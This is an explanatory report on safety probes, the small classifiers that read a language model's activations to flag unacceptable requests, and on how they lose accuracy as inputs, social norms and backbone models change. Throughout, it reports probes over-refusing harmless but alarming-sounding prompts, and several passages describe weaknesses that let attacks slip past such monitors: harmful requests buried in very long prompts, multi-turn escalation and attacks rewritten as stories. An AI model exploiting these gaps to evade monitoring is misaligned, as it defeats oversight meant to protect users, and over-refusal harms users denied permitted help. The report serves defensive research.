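# Keeping a safety probe accurate as social norms change

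## What is a safety probe, and what can make it wrong over time?

A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and classifies a request or reply as acceptable or unacceptable. Companies run probes alongside chatbots to catch misuse, and Google has put some into public versions of its Gemini model, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A probe learns from examples labelled by people or other models, then stays the same until somebody retrains it. It can become less accurate when users ask about new things, when the company replaces the underlying language model, or when people change their minds about what a chatbot should refuse to do.

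### From text to decision

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, called the token's hidden state or activation. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that is common in this literature, has 32 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector at the end of a prompt depends on all the tokens before it, so it can hold information about the whole request.

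The simplest probe takes one such vector, h, and computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of each weight times its matching number. The bias b is a single number added to that sum. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the total to a number p between 0 and 1, which developers read as the probability that the input is unacceptable. For example, if h had only two numbers, (2, −1), with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe would have 4,097 numbers, including the bias.

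Developers differ on which hidden state to use. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) averages the vectors of all the tokens in a prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) starts from the same formula but applies it at each token, so a score is available before the model finishes its reply.

To train the probe, developers run each labelled example through the language model (the backbone), store the hidden state h, and attach a label y: 1 for unacceptable, 0 for acceptable. They then look for the w and b that minimise the total cross-entropy loss, leaving the backbone unchanged. The loss for one example is −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], which is small when p is close to the label and grows without limit as p approaches the opposite label. If the developers train on one example at a time, each step replaces w with w +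 η(y − p)h, where η is a small step size. An unacceptable example adds a little of its hidden state to w, which raises the score of that example and of every other input whose hidden state points in a similar direction. The procedure doesn't refer to harm itself, so the probe learns whatever separates the examples someone labelled unacceptable from those labelled acceptable.

To turn scores into decisions, the deployer (the organisation that runs the probe) sets a threshold, and the probe flags every input that scores at or above it. The toy input above scored 0.82, so it would be flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. A flag can trigger a refusal or send the exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier.

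### SafeSwitch

In *SafeSwitch*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) built a complete system around this idea. They first plotted hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B for three kinds of exchange: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. The three groups overlapped in the early layers. In the deep layers they separated along two nearly perpendicular directions, one for whether the request was harmful and one for whether the model would comply.

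So the team trained two probes (they call them probers) and multiplied the outputs:

p(unsafe reply) = p(unsafe instruction) × p(compliance)

If a user asks for ways to poison a neighbour's dog, the first prober might give the request 0.95. If the backbone is about to refuse, the compliance prober might give 0.1, so the product of the two scores is about 0.1 and SafeSwitch leaves the reply alone. If the compliance score is 0.8 instead, the product is 0.76. That exceeds the system's threshold of 0.5, so SafeSwitch replaces the model's final output layer with one trained to write refusals with explanations. The first prober does better before the backbone has written anything, because the harmfulness of a request depends on the request alone. The compliance prober does better once it can read a few tokens of the reply, and the team settled on three.

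Each prober is a two-layer network with fewer than a million parameters, so it is not strictly linear. But the second layer improves accuracy only slightly. An earlier version of the paper, *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (2025), compared designs on a simpler task, with one prober and no reply tokens. The single-layer design reached an F1 score (an accuracy measure defined below) of 84.20, against 85.44 for the two-layer design. Most of the processing happens in the backbone, and these probers should develop the same problems over time as a linear probe.

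The training data came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests in 45 categories that a model is supposed to refuse. To keep the probers from learning style instead of content, the team had GPT-4 write a harmless version of each request with the same sentence structure. For example, the request about the dog became a request for desserts to serve at a friend's party. The team also added some ordinary factual questions, for a total of 11,000 instructions, and used four fifths of them for training.

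The probers wrongly flagged "How do I kill a mosquito in my room?", a question about discrimination under Jim Crow, and a question about bombing the enemy base in a video game. They missed a request for a sign praising Shinto, the Japanese religion. This counts as a miss because the benchmark classifies promoting a religion as something to refuse. Many people would agree with the prober instead, and a deployer with a different rule would score the same output as correct.

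### Counting the errors

Suppose a probe sees 1,000 requests, of which 100 are unacceptable by the deployer's standard.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of unacceptable inputs that the probe flags. If it flags 90 of 100, its recall is 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable inputs that it flags, so flagging 45 of 900 gives a rate of 5%. These two rates make up the probe's operating point at a particular threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the probe flag more unacceptable inputs, but also more acceptable ones.

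AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a probe ranks inputs and doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unacceptable input scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 1.0 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means no better than chance. Researchers like it for comparing probes, but it is not enough for a deployer, because a probe can rank inputs well and still have its threshold in the wrong place. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports this problem in probes that detect harmful requests. A threshold that suited one dataset did not suit another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful.

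F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are right. It is twice the number of correct flags, divided by twice the number of correct flags plus all the errors. For the table, that gives 180/(180 + 45 + 10), or about 77%. F1 also rises with the share of requests that are unacceptable. If half of the 1,000 requests were unacceptable, the same probe would have an F1 of 92%, even with the same recall and false-positive rate.

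SafeSwitch's probe reached an F1 of over 90% on Llama-3.1-8B with three reply tokens, and over 87% across all four models tested. The data paired each harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart, but most live traffic is harmless, so these scores don't show how well the probe would perform in service. Tests of the whole system show the trade-off more directly. With SafeSwitch on, the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered fell from 58% to under 7%. On TrustLLM, a benchmark not used to train the probe, it fell from 19% to under 8%. However, the model's score for answering harmless prompts that sound alarming, measured on XSTest, also fell, from 73.5% to 62.5%.

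### Why use a probe at all?

The main alternative to a probe is a guard model, a separate language model trained to classify prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. It processes the text from scratch, which takes a full extra run of a large network for every exchange. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring everything with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. A probe reuses the hidden states that the backbone computes to write its reply, so the only added computation is the probe's own arithmetic.

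Even fairly elaborate probes need little computation. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes probes on a frozen Llama-3.1-8B with 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the backbone. They reached F1 scores of 99% on one benchmark of harmful content and 83% and 84% on two others, so quoting a single accuracy figure for probes would be misleading.

The drawback of this saving is that a probe can access the text only through one particular backbone. A guard model processes the text itself, so it can still do so when the deployer replaces the chatbot.

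### Three things that can change

The backbone computes a hidden state φ(x) from a text x, and the probe turns it into a score, p = σ(w·φ(x) + b). The probe can become inaccurate over time if any of three things changes: the texts that arrive, the correct answers for them, or φ.

An input shift is a change in the distribution of texts the probe receives, which statisticians write as P(x). For example, a new video game might have players poison the mayor of a village, and thousands of them might ask a chatbot for the best recipe. The right decision is to let these requests through, as it would have been a year earlier, but the probe's training data had very little like them. The fault is in w, which fits these requests poorly because few or no similar examples constrained it. The threshold may also no longer give the intended false-positive rate, say 5%, because the deployer chose it using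 last year's traffic.

A norm change alters P(y|x), the correct label given the text. Suppose a country legalises growing cannabis at home, and a deployer there decides that its chatbot may now help. The question "How do I grow cannabis in my flat?" still produces the same hidden state and the same high score, but the score is now wrong because w and b accurately reflect labels that are out of date. Raising the threshold would not fix this, because it would also let through requests on unrelated subjects that score about as high.

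The third change is a backbone update, in which the deployer installs a new version of the model. The question about the mosquito still means the same thing and deserves the same answer, but its hidden state is different, and w still points in a direction that was right for the old model. In *Linear Probes Transfer*, the safety direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees in newer models derived from the same base, but probes from the base model kept a similar AUROC on them. This is partly because the cosine of 35 degrees is about 0.82, so a probe aimed along the old direction would still pick up roughly four fifths of the separation if nothing else had changed. There is no such assurance for a less closely related backbone, and if its hidden states have a different number of dimensions, the old w cannot be used at all.

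*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the first two cases. In virtual drift, new kinds of input appear but everything seen earlier keeps its original label. In real drift, the label for the same input can change. Both can happen at once, as when legalising cannabis changes the labels of some existing requests and also brings new questions from first-time growers. The paper also points out that real drift may affect only a small region of the inputs. For example, the new rule on cannabis doesn't change how requests for nerve agents should be labelled.

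### Learning in sequence

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a model on data arriving in sequence, aiming to add new abilities while keeping the old ones. It is the obvious source of methods for updating a probe, and this report covers its algorithms later.

The field grew out of the problem of catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier performance caused by training on new data. In the textbook case, described by Cossu and colleagues, a neural network is trained to recognise handwritten 0s and 1s, then 2s and 3s, and so on up to 9, and by the end its accuracy on the early digits is close to zero. A probe is vulnerable to the same problem because all its decisions use the same w. The training step described earlier adds a multiple of the new example's hidden state to w, which also shifts the scores of old inputs.

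The field's remedies mostly assume that what a model learned earlier stays correct. Cossu and colleagues say that continual learning typically treats drift as virtual and rarely studies streams in which earlier labels become wrong. In *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize work that treats past data as static. But even their own benchmarks change how images of a class look and keep the class names the same, so they do not closely resemble a change in social norms.

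Replay, the most popular remedy, stores a sample of old examples and mixes them into each new round of training, which can preserve outdated labels. *Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift* (2021) points out that such methods assume a stored example's class never changes. It gives the example of a recommender system whose user's tastes have changed, so that some of the stored examples are now false. Suppose a safety probe's store holds 500 copies of the cannabis question labelled unacceptable, and the deployer adds 50 labelled acceptable. All 550 have the same hidden state, so the probe must give them the same score. The score that minimises their cross-entropy loss is the share labelled unacceptable, 500/550, or about 0.91, so the probe keeps flagging the question.

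Emptying the store would fix the cannabis question, but the probe could then forget everything else, including the many old labels that still hold. A norm change calls for selective forgetting, which Cossu and colleagues consider hard in deep networks because different pieces of knowledge share the same internal representations.

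## What counts as a change of norm, and who can declare one?

Every label in a probe's training data reflects a rule that held in a particular place at a particular time. The function y(x, c, t) gives the correct label for a request x in a setting c (such as a country, or a company that has bought access to the chatbot) at time t. As before, 1 means unacceptable and 0 means acceptable. A norm has changed if y differs between two dates for the same request in the same setting. A new prohibition turns some 0s into 1s, and a relaxation turns some 1s into 0s. Sometimes only the boundary within a category moves, and only a few borderline requests switch labels. The label can also differ between two settings on the same day, which becomes a problem when a deployer uses a probe trained for one country or customer for another.

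### A new prohibition: the EU's ban on "nudification"

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. The EU's AI Act did not explicitly ban them until July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended it. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A companion clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

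If a deployer's image generator used to accept requests to undress a colleague in an uploaded photo, the label for those requests in the EU changed from 0 to 1 by 2 December. But a deployer that already refused them has no labels to change, so a probe does not always go out of date when a law takes effect.

The ban also applies to AI systems rather than to single requests. A provider breaks it by selling a system built for this purpose, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces such images and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists prompt guardrails and content classifiers as possible safeguards, so a probe could be part of a provider's compliance. Someone at the company still has to translate the law into labels for prompts, and a prompt doesn't always contain the facts that the law depends on, such as consent. The same photo and words could come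 from the person in the picture or from a former partner, and the hidden state contains nothing to distinguish the two unless the conversation does.

### Relaxations, moved boundaries and local rules

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) contains several kinds of change. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced it on 15 August 2025, and the new rules took effect a month later.

The clearest relaxation concerns politics. An earlier announcement, *Updating our usage policy*, says Anthropic had consistently prohibited political lobbying and campaigning. Users complained that the blanket ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic now prohibits uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes, or target voters and campaigns. The label for a request for a leaflet supporting a town council candidate would therefore probably change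 from 1 to 0, although old training data would still label such requests 1. A request for a message giving voters the wrong polling date would still be labelled 1.

The same update added a section on malicious attacks against computers, networks and infrastructure. Part of this apparently new prohibition may only spell out an existing rule, since Anthropic didn't say that it had allowed such attacks before. The company also rewrote its rules on law enforcement but said that this didn't change what is allowed, so a deployer shouldn't change any labels because of the new wording.

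Anthropic requires extra safeguards for what it calls high-risk uses, such as legal, financial and employment advice. These safeguards include human oversight and telling people that they are dealing with AI. Anthropic changed, or at least clarified, the scope of these requirements by specifying that they apply when the model's output reaches consumers, not in dealings between businesses. This doesn't make any request forbidden or permitted, so a probe that only separates forbidden requests from permitted ones might need no new labels, though a probe that sends requests to a human reviewer would need some.

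Under the EU ban, changing the background or brightness of an existing intimate image doesn't count as manipulation, but an edit that exposes more of the body does. The ban doesn't cover cartoonish pictures. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how to apply the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so the boundary may shift in practice after the ban has started. Small shifts like this could be harder for a probe to handle than a wholesale ban, because requests on either side of the line use nearly the same words and their hidden states are probably close together.

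Norms can also differ by place and by customer. The EU's ban on generating child abuse material has an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which can cover police investigations and tests of whether a system complies. The label for such a use can therefore depend on the member state. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Privacy rules can vary even between workplaces. An office might let staff look up each other's phone numbers when a hospital would not. A probe with one set of weights and one threshold makes the same decision whenever the hidden states are identical, so it can't apply two different rules unless the text shows which one applies.

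### Lasting disagreement

Laws and company policies have a date and an author, so a deployer can tell when they change. Disagreement among ordinary people usually has neither, and it can last for years without any norm changing.

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this disagreement in *PluriHarms*. They took 5,692 risky prompts from AIR-Bench 2024, an existing safety benchmark, and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write 11 versions of each, from completely harmless to unmistakably harmful. An algorithm then picked 150 of these 62,612 prompts, with a target of 64% from the three middle levels of harm. The team recruited 100 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform, and each rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100, for a total of 15,000 ratings. The scale's example of a 0 was a question about today's weather in Seattle, and its example of a 100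 was a question about how to traffic children across borders.

Average ratings rose with the intended level of harm (the rank correlation was 0.59). People disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range, from 0.4 to 0.8. One such prompt was a question about which objects appear most often in academic literature on self-harm. A researcher, a worried parent or someone at risk might ask it. Since the team selected prompts to provoke disagreement, the results don't show how often people disagree about ordinary traffic.

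Prompt content had the largest influence on ratings, explaining about 27% of the variation. Prompts involving harm to children, self-harm or crime got higher ratings, while those involving psychological or social harms got relatively lower ones. Raters' traits explained 2.3% of the variation by themselves, and 6.9% when the statistical model included combinations of traits. Raters who used social media more or had experienced more online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, while those who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ones.

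These percentages are small partly because most of the variation in this design comes from the prompts. Political differences were larger in combination with experience of online toxicity. Race and sexual orientation didn't predict ratings by themselves, but they slightly changed how much a prompt's connection to child harm affected the rating. How strict one group is relative to another therefore depends on the subject, so a deployer couldn't represent the disagreement by giving each group a single threshold.

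Li and colleagues then tested whether AI models could predict an individual's ratings. They gave each model 100 prompts with ratings and asked it to predict the person's ratings of the other 50. The example ratings were either that person's own or averages over all the raters. The table gives the average error on the 100-point scale.

| Model | Fitted to average ratings | Fitted to the individual |
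|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 25.6 | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 25.0 | 20.1 |
| SafetyAnalyst (a specialised safety model) | 36.1 | 31.1 |
| Random guessing | 38.6 | – |

Personal examples reduced GPT-4.1's error by about 23%. The average ratings barely improved on the model's error of 26.3 with no examples. When GPT-4.1 summarized the person's values from their ratings and predicted from that summary, its error was 23.3, which was worse than using the ratings themselves. Even the best result is off by nearly 20 points, enough to turn a 50 into a 30 or a 70.

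WildGuard, a guard model, had an error of 36.4 when scored on its probability that a prompt was unsafe, and 40.3 when scored on its yes-or-no label. The second error is worse than random guessing, partly because a yes-or-no label counts as 0 or 100, which puts it 50 points away from a person who answers 50. A safety probe's flag would have the same problem. The experiment didn't include a probe, and few users would rate 100 prompts so that a company could fit one to them. The experiment does show that a model trained on average labels loses information about individuals that it could otherwise have used.

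### An average can change when nobody has changed their mind

All the PluriHarms ratings come from a single study, so they say nothing about change over time. But the differences between raters create a trap for a company that collects new labels every year. Suppose that heavy users of social media rate a borderline request at 60 on average, and everyone else rates it at 40. (These numbers are invented, and the gap is probably larger than a typical one.) If heavy users make up a share s of the annotators, the average is

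60s + 40(1 − s)

In the first year, half the annotators are heavy users, and the average rating is 50. In the second year, the company recruits through a different website, 80% of the annotators are heavy users, and the average is 56. If the company labels anything above 55 as unacceptable, the label flips, even though nobody has changed their opinion. Heavy users rate 20 points higher on average than the other annotators, so increasing their share from 50% to 80% raises the overall average by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. A change in who is recruited can also hide a real change in opinion. If everyone had become 6 points more lenient in the meantime, the second average would also have been 50.

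The company can weight the second year's ratings so that heavy users again make up half of the total. Weighting corrects only for traits the company has recorded, and measured traits explained little of the variation in PluriHarms. A better check is to have some of the same people rate the same requests in both years. If their answers shift in the same direction, opinion has probably changed, at least among them.

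Large surveys suggest that norms change over the long run. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in 10 situations, such as cursing in a library or flirting at a funeral. For 26 of the societies, the team compared the answers with a study from twenty years earlier. Norms had become more permissive overall, but less permissive for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. The result for vulgarity contradicted the team's prediction that vulgar behaviour would become more acceptable as societies became more individualistic.

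The two surveys didn't follow the same people. In the newer one, the average age was 27, at least 55% of participants were students, and recruitment methods varied between sites. If the earlier sample was different, some of the difference in results may not reflect changed opinions. A deployer also can't work out what a chatbot should refuse from a survey about behaviour on buses and in restaurants. The results are still relevant because the change went in both directions, and raising a probe's threshold to suit a more permissive public would also loosen the categories where people had become stricter.

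The wording of the question can shift labels too. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of government and computer science at Johns Hopkins University, describes an experiment on this in *Community Perspective*, an interview for the AI research initiative AI2050. She and her colleagues showed people pictures of clothing. They asked one group whether an outfit had short sleeves and another whether it broke a rule against short sleeves. The answers should logically match, but people were generally less likely to report a broken rule. So if a company changes its instructions from "does this prompt describe a weapon?" to "does this prompt break our weapons policy?", the share of positive labels could fall even though the policy is the same.

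Annotator error is easier to deal with, because someone who labels "how do I shoot a wedding in low light?" as a threat will usually correct it on a second look. An annotator who holds a different view will give the same answer again, with the same reasons. Neither case changes y, so training the probe on the differing labels would teach it a norm change that never happened.

### Whose judgment should the probe learn?

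So far this report has called y the "correct" label without saying who decides what is correct. One option is for the deployer to decide, based on the law and its own written policy. The deployer answers for the probe's decisions, and it can defend a label by pointing to a text that users and courts can read. Annotators who disagree can consult the same text, and any change to it has a known date.

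But written rules often arrive late. The nudification ban wasn't in the Commission's original proposal of November 2025, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, introduced it in March 2026, and it took effect about nine months later. The apps were in widespread use before then. Rules also leave gaps. Annotators have to decide what makes a political message "deceptive", so their own views still influence the labels. A company's policy has the further weakness that the people who must live with it didn't write it.

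Following surveyed opinion would give those people more of a say. A survey can also detect a change before any legislature acts on it, and 100 raters can notice objections that a small policy team would miss. But an average may describe hardly anyone's view when opinion is split, and it depends on who answers and how the question is phrased. Majorities may also overlook harm that mostly affects other people. In PluriHarms, psychological and social harms were associated with lower ratings, so a probe trained on those ratings might let through more harassment than the people harassed would accept. Surveys seem to me better suited to finding where a policy needs review than to setting labels directly.

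Hadfield thinks a group's norms come from its members' continual reactions to one another, and can shift as those reactions do. "Human values are not ground truth, they are the equilibrium," she told AI2050. In her view, neither a list of rules nor a poll captures how groups settle what is acceptable. Groups also build what she calls normative institutions, which settle disputes about what is allowed. Examples include courts and the elders of the Turkana, a people in Kenya with whom she has done fieldwork.

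In that study the researchers described cases to Turkana participants, such as one where the elders order a goat thief to give the victim three goats, and asked whether they would help the victim collect. Participants felt less obliged to help if the elders had not announced their meeting in every village, as required. Hadfield was still analysing the data at the time of the interview and gave no figures. If the finding holds up, people care about how a decision was reached as well as what it was, and a company that changes a rule without explanation may get less cooperation than one that consults first.

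She makes a similar criticism of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. She argues that a constitution makes sense only as part of a process in which courts interpret it and the public can contest it. She would like AI systems to take in people's reactions as they work, and to consult another model or convene "a little jury" when unsure. The best argument for this approach is that it would respond to local norms that no central policy team knows about.

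One problem is deciding which community's norms to use. A Nigerian employee of a German firm might use an American company's chatbot, and three sets of norms could apply. Communities can also approve of practices that hurt their own members, such as tracking a spouse's phone. And if a probe learned from live reactions, anyone who organised enough fake ones could manipulate it. Hadfield describes a direction for research, not a tested system that solves these problems.

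That risk of manipulation is one of the better reasons to hold some categories fixed regardless of opinion. Anthropic, for example, strictly prohibits child sexual abuse material. A probe that wrongly keeps blocking a harmless request inconveniences the user, but wrongly relaxing a rule on child abuse material or nerve agents could do permanent damage. When the harms are this unequal, a deployer can reasonably ignore an apparent shift in opinion, because the shift is more likely to come from a bad sample or an attack than from a good reason to relax the rule.

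Someone still has to choose the list, and a long list would preserve that person's mistakes. Anthropic described its ban on political campaigning as consistent, then decided it was too broad. Even the EU's ban on generating child abuse material allows for police work and safety testing. A short list would help, and so would a slower procedure for changing it. New survey results or user feedback could prompt a review but never change the labels automatically.

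## How much accuracy does a fixed probe lose when users' inputs change?

A probe that is nearly perfect on its own test data can miss most harmful requests from a new source, even if the norm and the backbone stay the same. The drop in accuracy depends on the probe's training data, how it combines the tokens of a long prompt, and whether anyone adjusts the threshold. Most of the evidence comes from training probes on some public datasets and testing them on others. Unlike the benchmark *JailbreaksOverTime*, these tests don't order the data by date. Switching datasets is a more sudden change than most services would see in a month, so the losses below are probably larger than those from ordinary drift.

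### From one dataset to another

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each probe used the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Probes trained on four fifths of a pair of datasets, one harmful and one harmless, were more than 98% accurate on the rest.

They then trained probes on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested the probes on new data from HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful requests, and Dolly, which contains only harmless ones. The table gives some of the results, with the paper's accuracy figures converted to recall and false-positive rates.

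| Backbone | Harmful training data | Accuracy on familiar datasets | Recall on HarmBench | Recall on AdvBench | False-positive rate on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
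| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 30.5% | 43.4% | 16.0% |

The highest recall on either new harmful dataset, across all seven models, was 43.4%. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless ones. These rates come from a single threshold, so they don't show directly how well the probes ranked the inputs. But when a probe flags harmless requests more often than harmful ones, lowering the threshold probably won't help much.

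One likely cause is the phrasing of the training data. Most ForbiddenQuestions prompts are questions, while most Alpaca prompts are instructions. A probe could separate the two quite well by classifying questions as harmful, but it would then miss AdvBench's harmful requests, which are mostly instructions.

### Testing for shortcuts

To find out what their probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases, on the same datasets. Most of these classifiers also exceeded 95% accuracy on familiar data. The original test was so easy that a high score on it is weak evidence of what a probe uses.

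In the next test, GPT-4o made harmful prompts harmless without changing their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca classified only 20.6% of the altered AdvBench prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased those prompts, the figure rose to 96.0%. Since the meaning was harmless both times, phrasing must explain most of the difference. Alarming words also had an effect. The probes had false-positive rates of 40% to 80% on XSTest's harmless prompts, such as a question about killing a Python process.

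There is strong evidence that these probes relied on phrasing, but the altered prompts were near-copies of prompts the probes had been trained to flag, and their training data contained no harmless prompts with the same phrasing. SafeSwitch used paired training prompts to try to prevent this reliance on phrasing.

XSTest allows a similar correction because alarming words appear in both its harmful and its harmless prompts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes trained on XSTest had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on types of XSTest prompt they hadn't seen, while the best text-only classifier scored 0.73. On OR-Bench, which other people wrote by a different method, the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64. Better training data helped the probes detect more than keywords, but much of their advantage over the text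 classifier disappeared on a new dataset.

### Long prompts and long conversations

Kramár and colleagues studied input changes that a commercial chatbot is likely to encounter. Their probes used hidden states from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and synthetic conversations, but not on very long prompts. To test long prompts, they placed short requests before, after or among large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

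| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-means attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
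| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The linear probe's accuracy collapses on long prompts because the probe averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose a 100-token attack scores 5 per token and the surrounding 900,000 tokens of code score −1 each. The average is about −0.9993 with the attack and exactly −1 without it. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of other tokens can still outweigh the relevant ones.

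Taking the highest token score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but a long prompt gives the probe more chances to make a mistake. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would be flagged about 59% of the time. The team's MultiMax design adds up the highest scores from several learned scoring rules. One version caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

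The rolling-means probe computes a weighted average over each stretch of 10 tokens and takes the highest, so the code can't dilute the signal from an attack and one odd token has less influence. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them, produced another design with similar overall error after trying about 2,500 designs. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

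Multi-turn attacks start with innocent or ambiguous questions and become harmful over several exchanges. They remained difficult to detect even though the training data included such conversations, so a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation. The rolling-means probe also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the text directly, missed 21%. Language models also have trouble with some of these shifts, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 55% of the long attacks.

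Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining a probe with a language model. The probe handles the clear cases, and the language model classifies those whose probe scores fall between two thresholds. With about 8% of cases going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. The team says its findings informed the probes that Google deployed. The test attacks were curated or synthetic, so the error rates in the table may differ from those in deployment.

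### Sharper boundaries can be less stable

The method for choosing a probe's weights also affects how well it works on new inputs. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared several methods on nine backbones and seven safety benchmarks. One method fits an optimised linear boundary, like the logistic regression described earlier. Another only averages each class's hidden states and scores a prompt by which average its own hidden state is closer to.

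Sim and Park tested the methods on new inputs by training on six benchmarks and testing on the seventh. They had chosen BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF in advance as a hard subset. They measured separation as the gap between the safe and unsafe averages divided by the spread within each class. When a hard benchmark was held out, the optimised boundary's separation fell from 2.80 on the training mixture to 0.85. The class-mean method's separation started much lower, at 1.05, but fell only to 0.96.

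An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose hidden states contain two features. One reflects harm, with a gap of 1 between classes and a spread of 1. The other is a quirk of phrasing in the training data, with a gap of 0.3 and a spread of 0.1. A probe that points from one class average to the other weights the features by their gaps, 1 and 0.3. An optimised probe weights them roughly by gap divided by variance, which gives 1 and 30, and it separates the training data about three times as well (3.16 against 1.09). If the quirk no longer differs between classes in new data, the optimised probe's separation falls to 0.32, while the class-average probe's is still 1.0. Sim and Park's results fit this pattern, but they don't identify which features caused the loss.

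The class-mean method had a smaller advantage in practice than in these separation figures. On the hard held-out benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.837, against 0.825 for the optimised boundary, and its recall at a 5% false-positive rate was 37.5%, against 33.8%. The optimised boundary was slightly ahead on average across all seven held-out benchmarks (0.882 against 0.874) and well ahead on familiar data (0.950 against 0.883). A deployer would have little reason to prefer class means everywhere, but they could be a useful second check on unfamiliar traffic.

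Some of the accuracy lost in tests like this may come from differences in the labels rather than the inputs. Benchmarks differ in what they count as harmful, so a probe trained on one benchmark's labels can lose accuracy on another's prompts. This is less of a problem for HarmBench and AdvBench, because most people would agree that their requests are harmful.

### Lost ranking and misplaced thresholds

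Suppose a probe flags requests that score above 0, and it gives two harmful requests scores of 3 and 2 and two harmless ones scores of −2 and −3. A new prompt format then lowers every score by 4. The probe now flags nothing, but the harmful requests still score highest, so moving the threshold to −4 fixes both errors. If the new format instead mixed the harmful and harmless scores together, no threshold would separate the two groups, and the developers would have to train new weights.

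In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of failure when they changed the format of a task. They gave language models simulated office scenarios, such as a request to share data with someone who wasn't authorized to see it. In one format, the model judged whether to allow or block a proposed action, and in the other, it chose what to do next. They trained probes on hidden states from the first format and applied them unchanged to the second.

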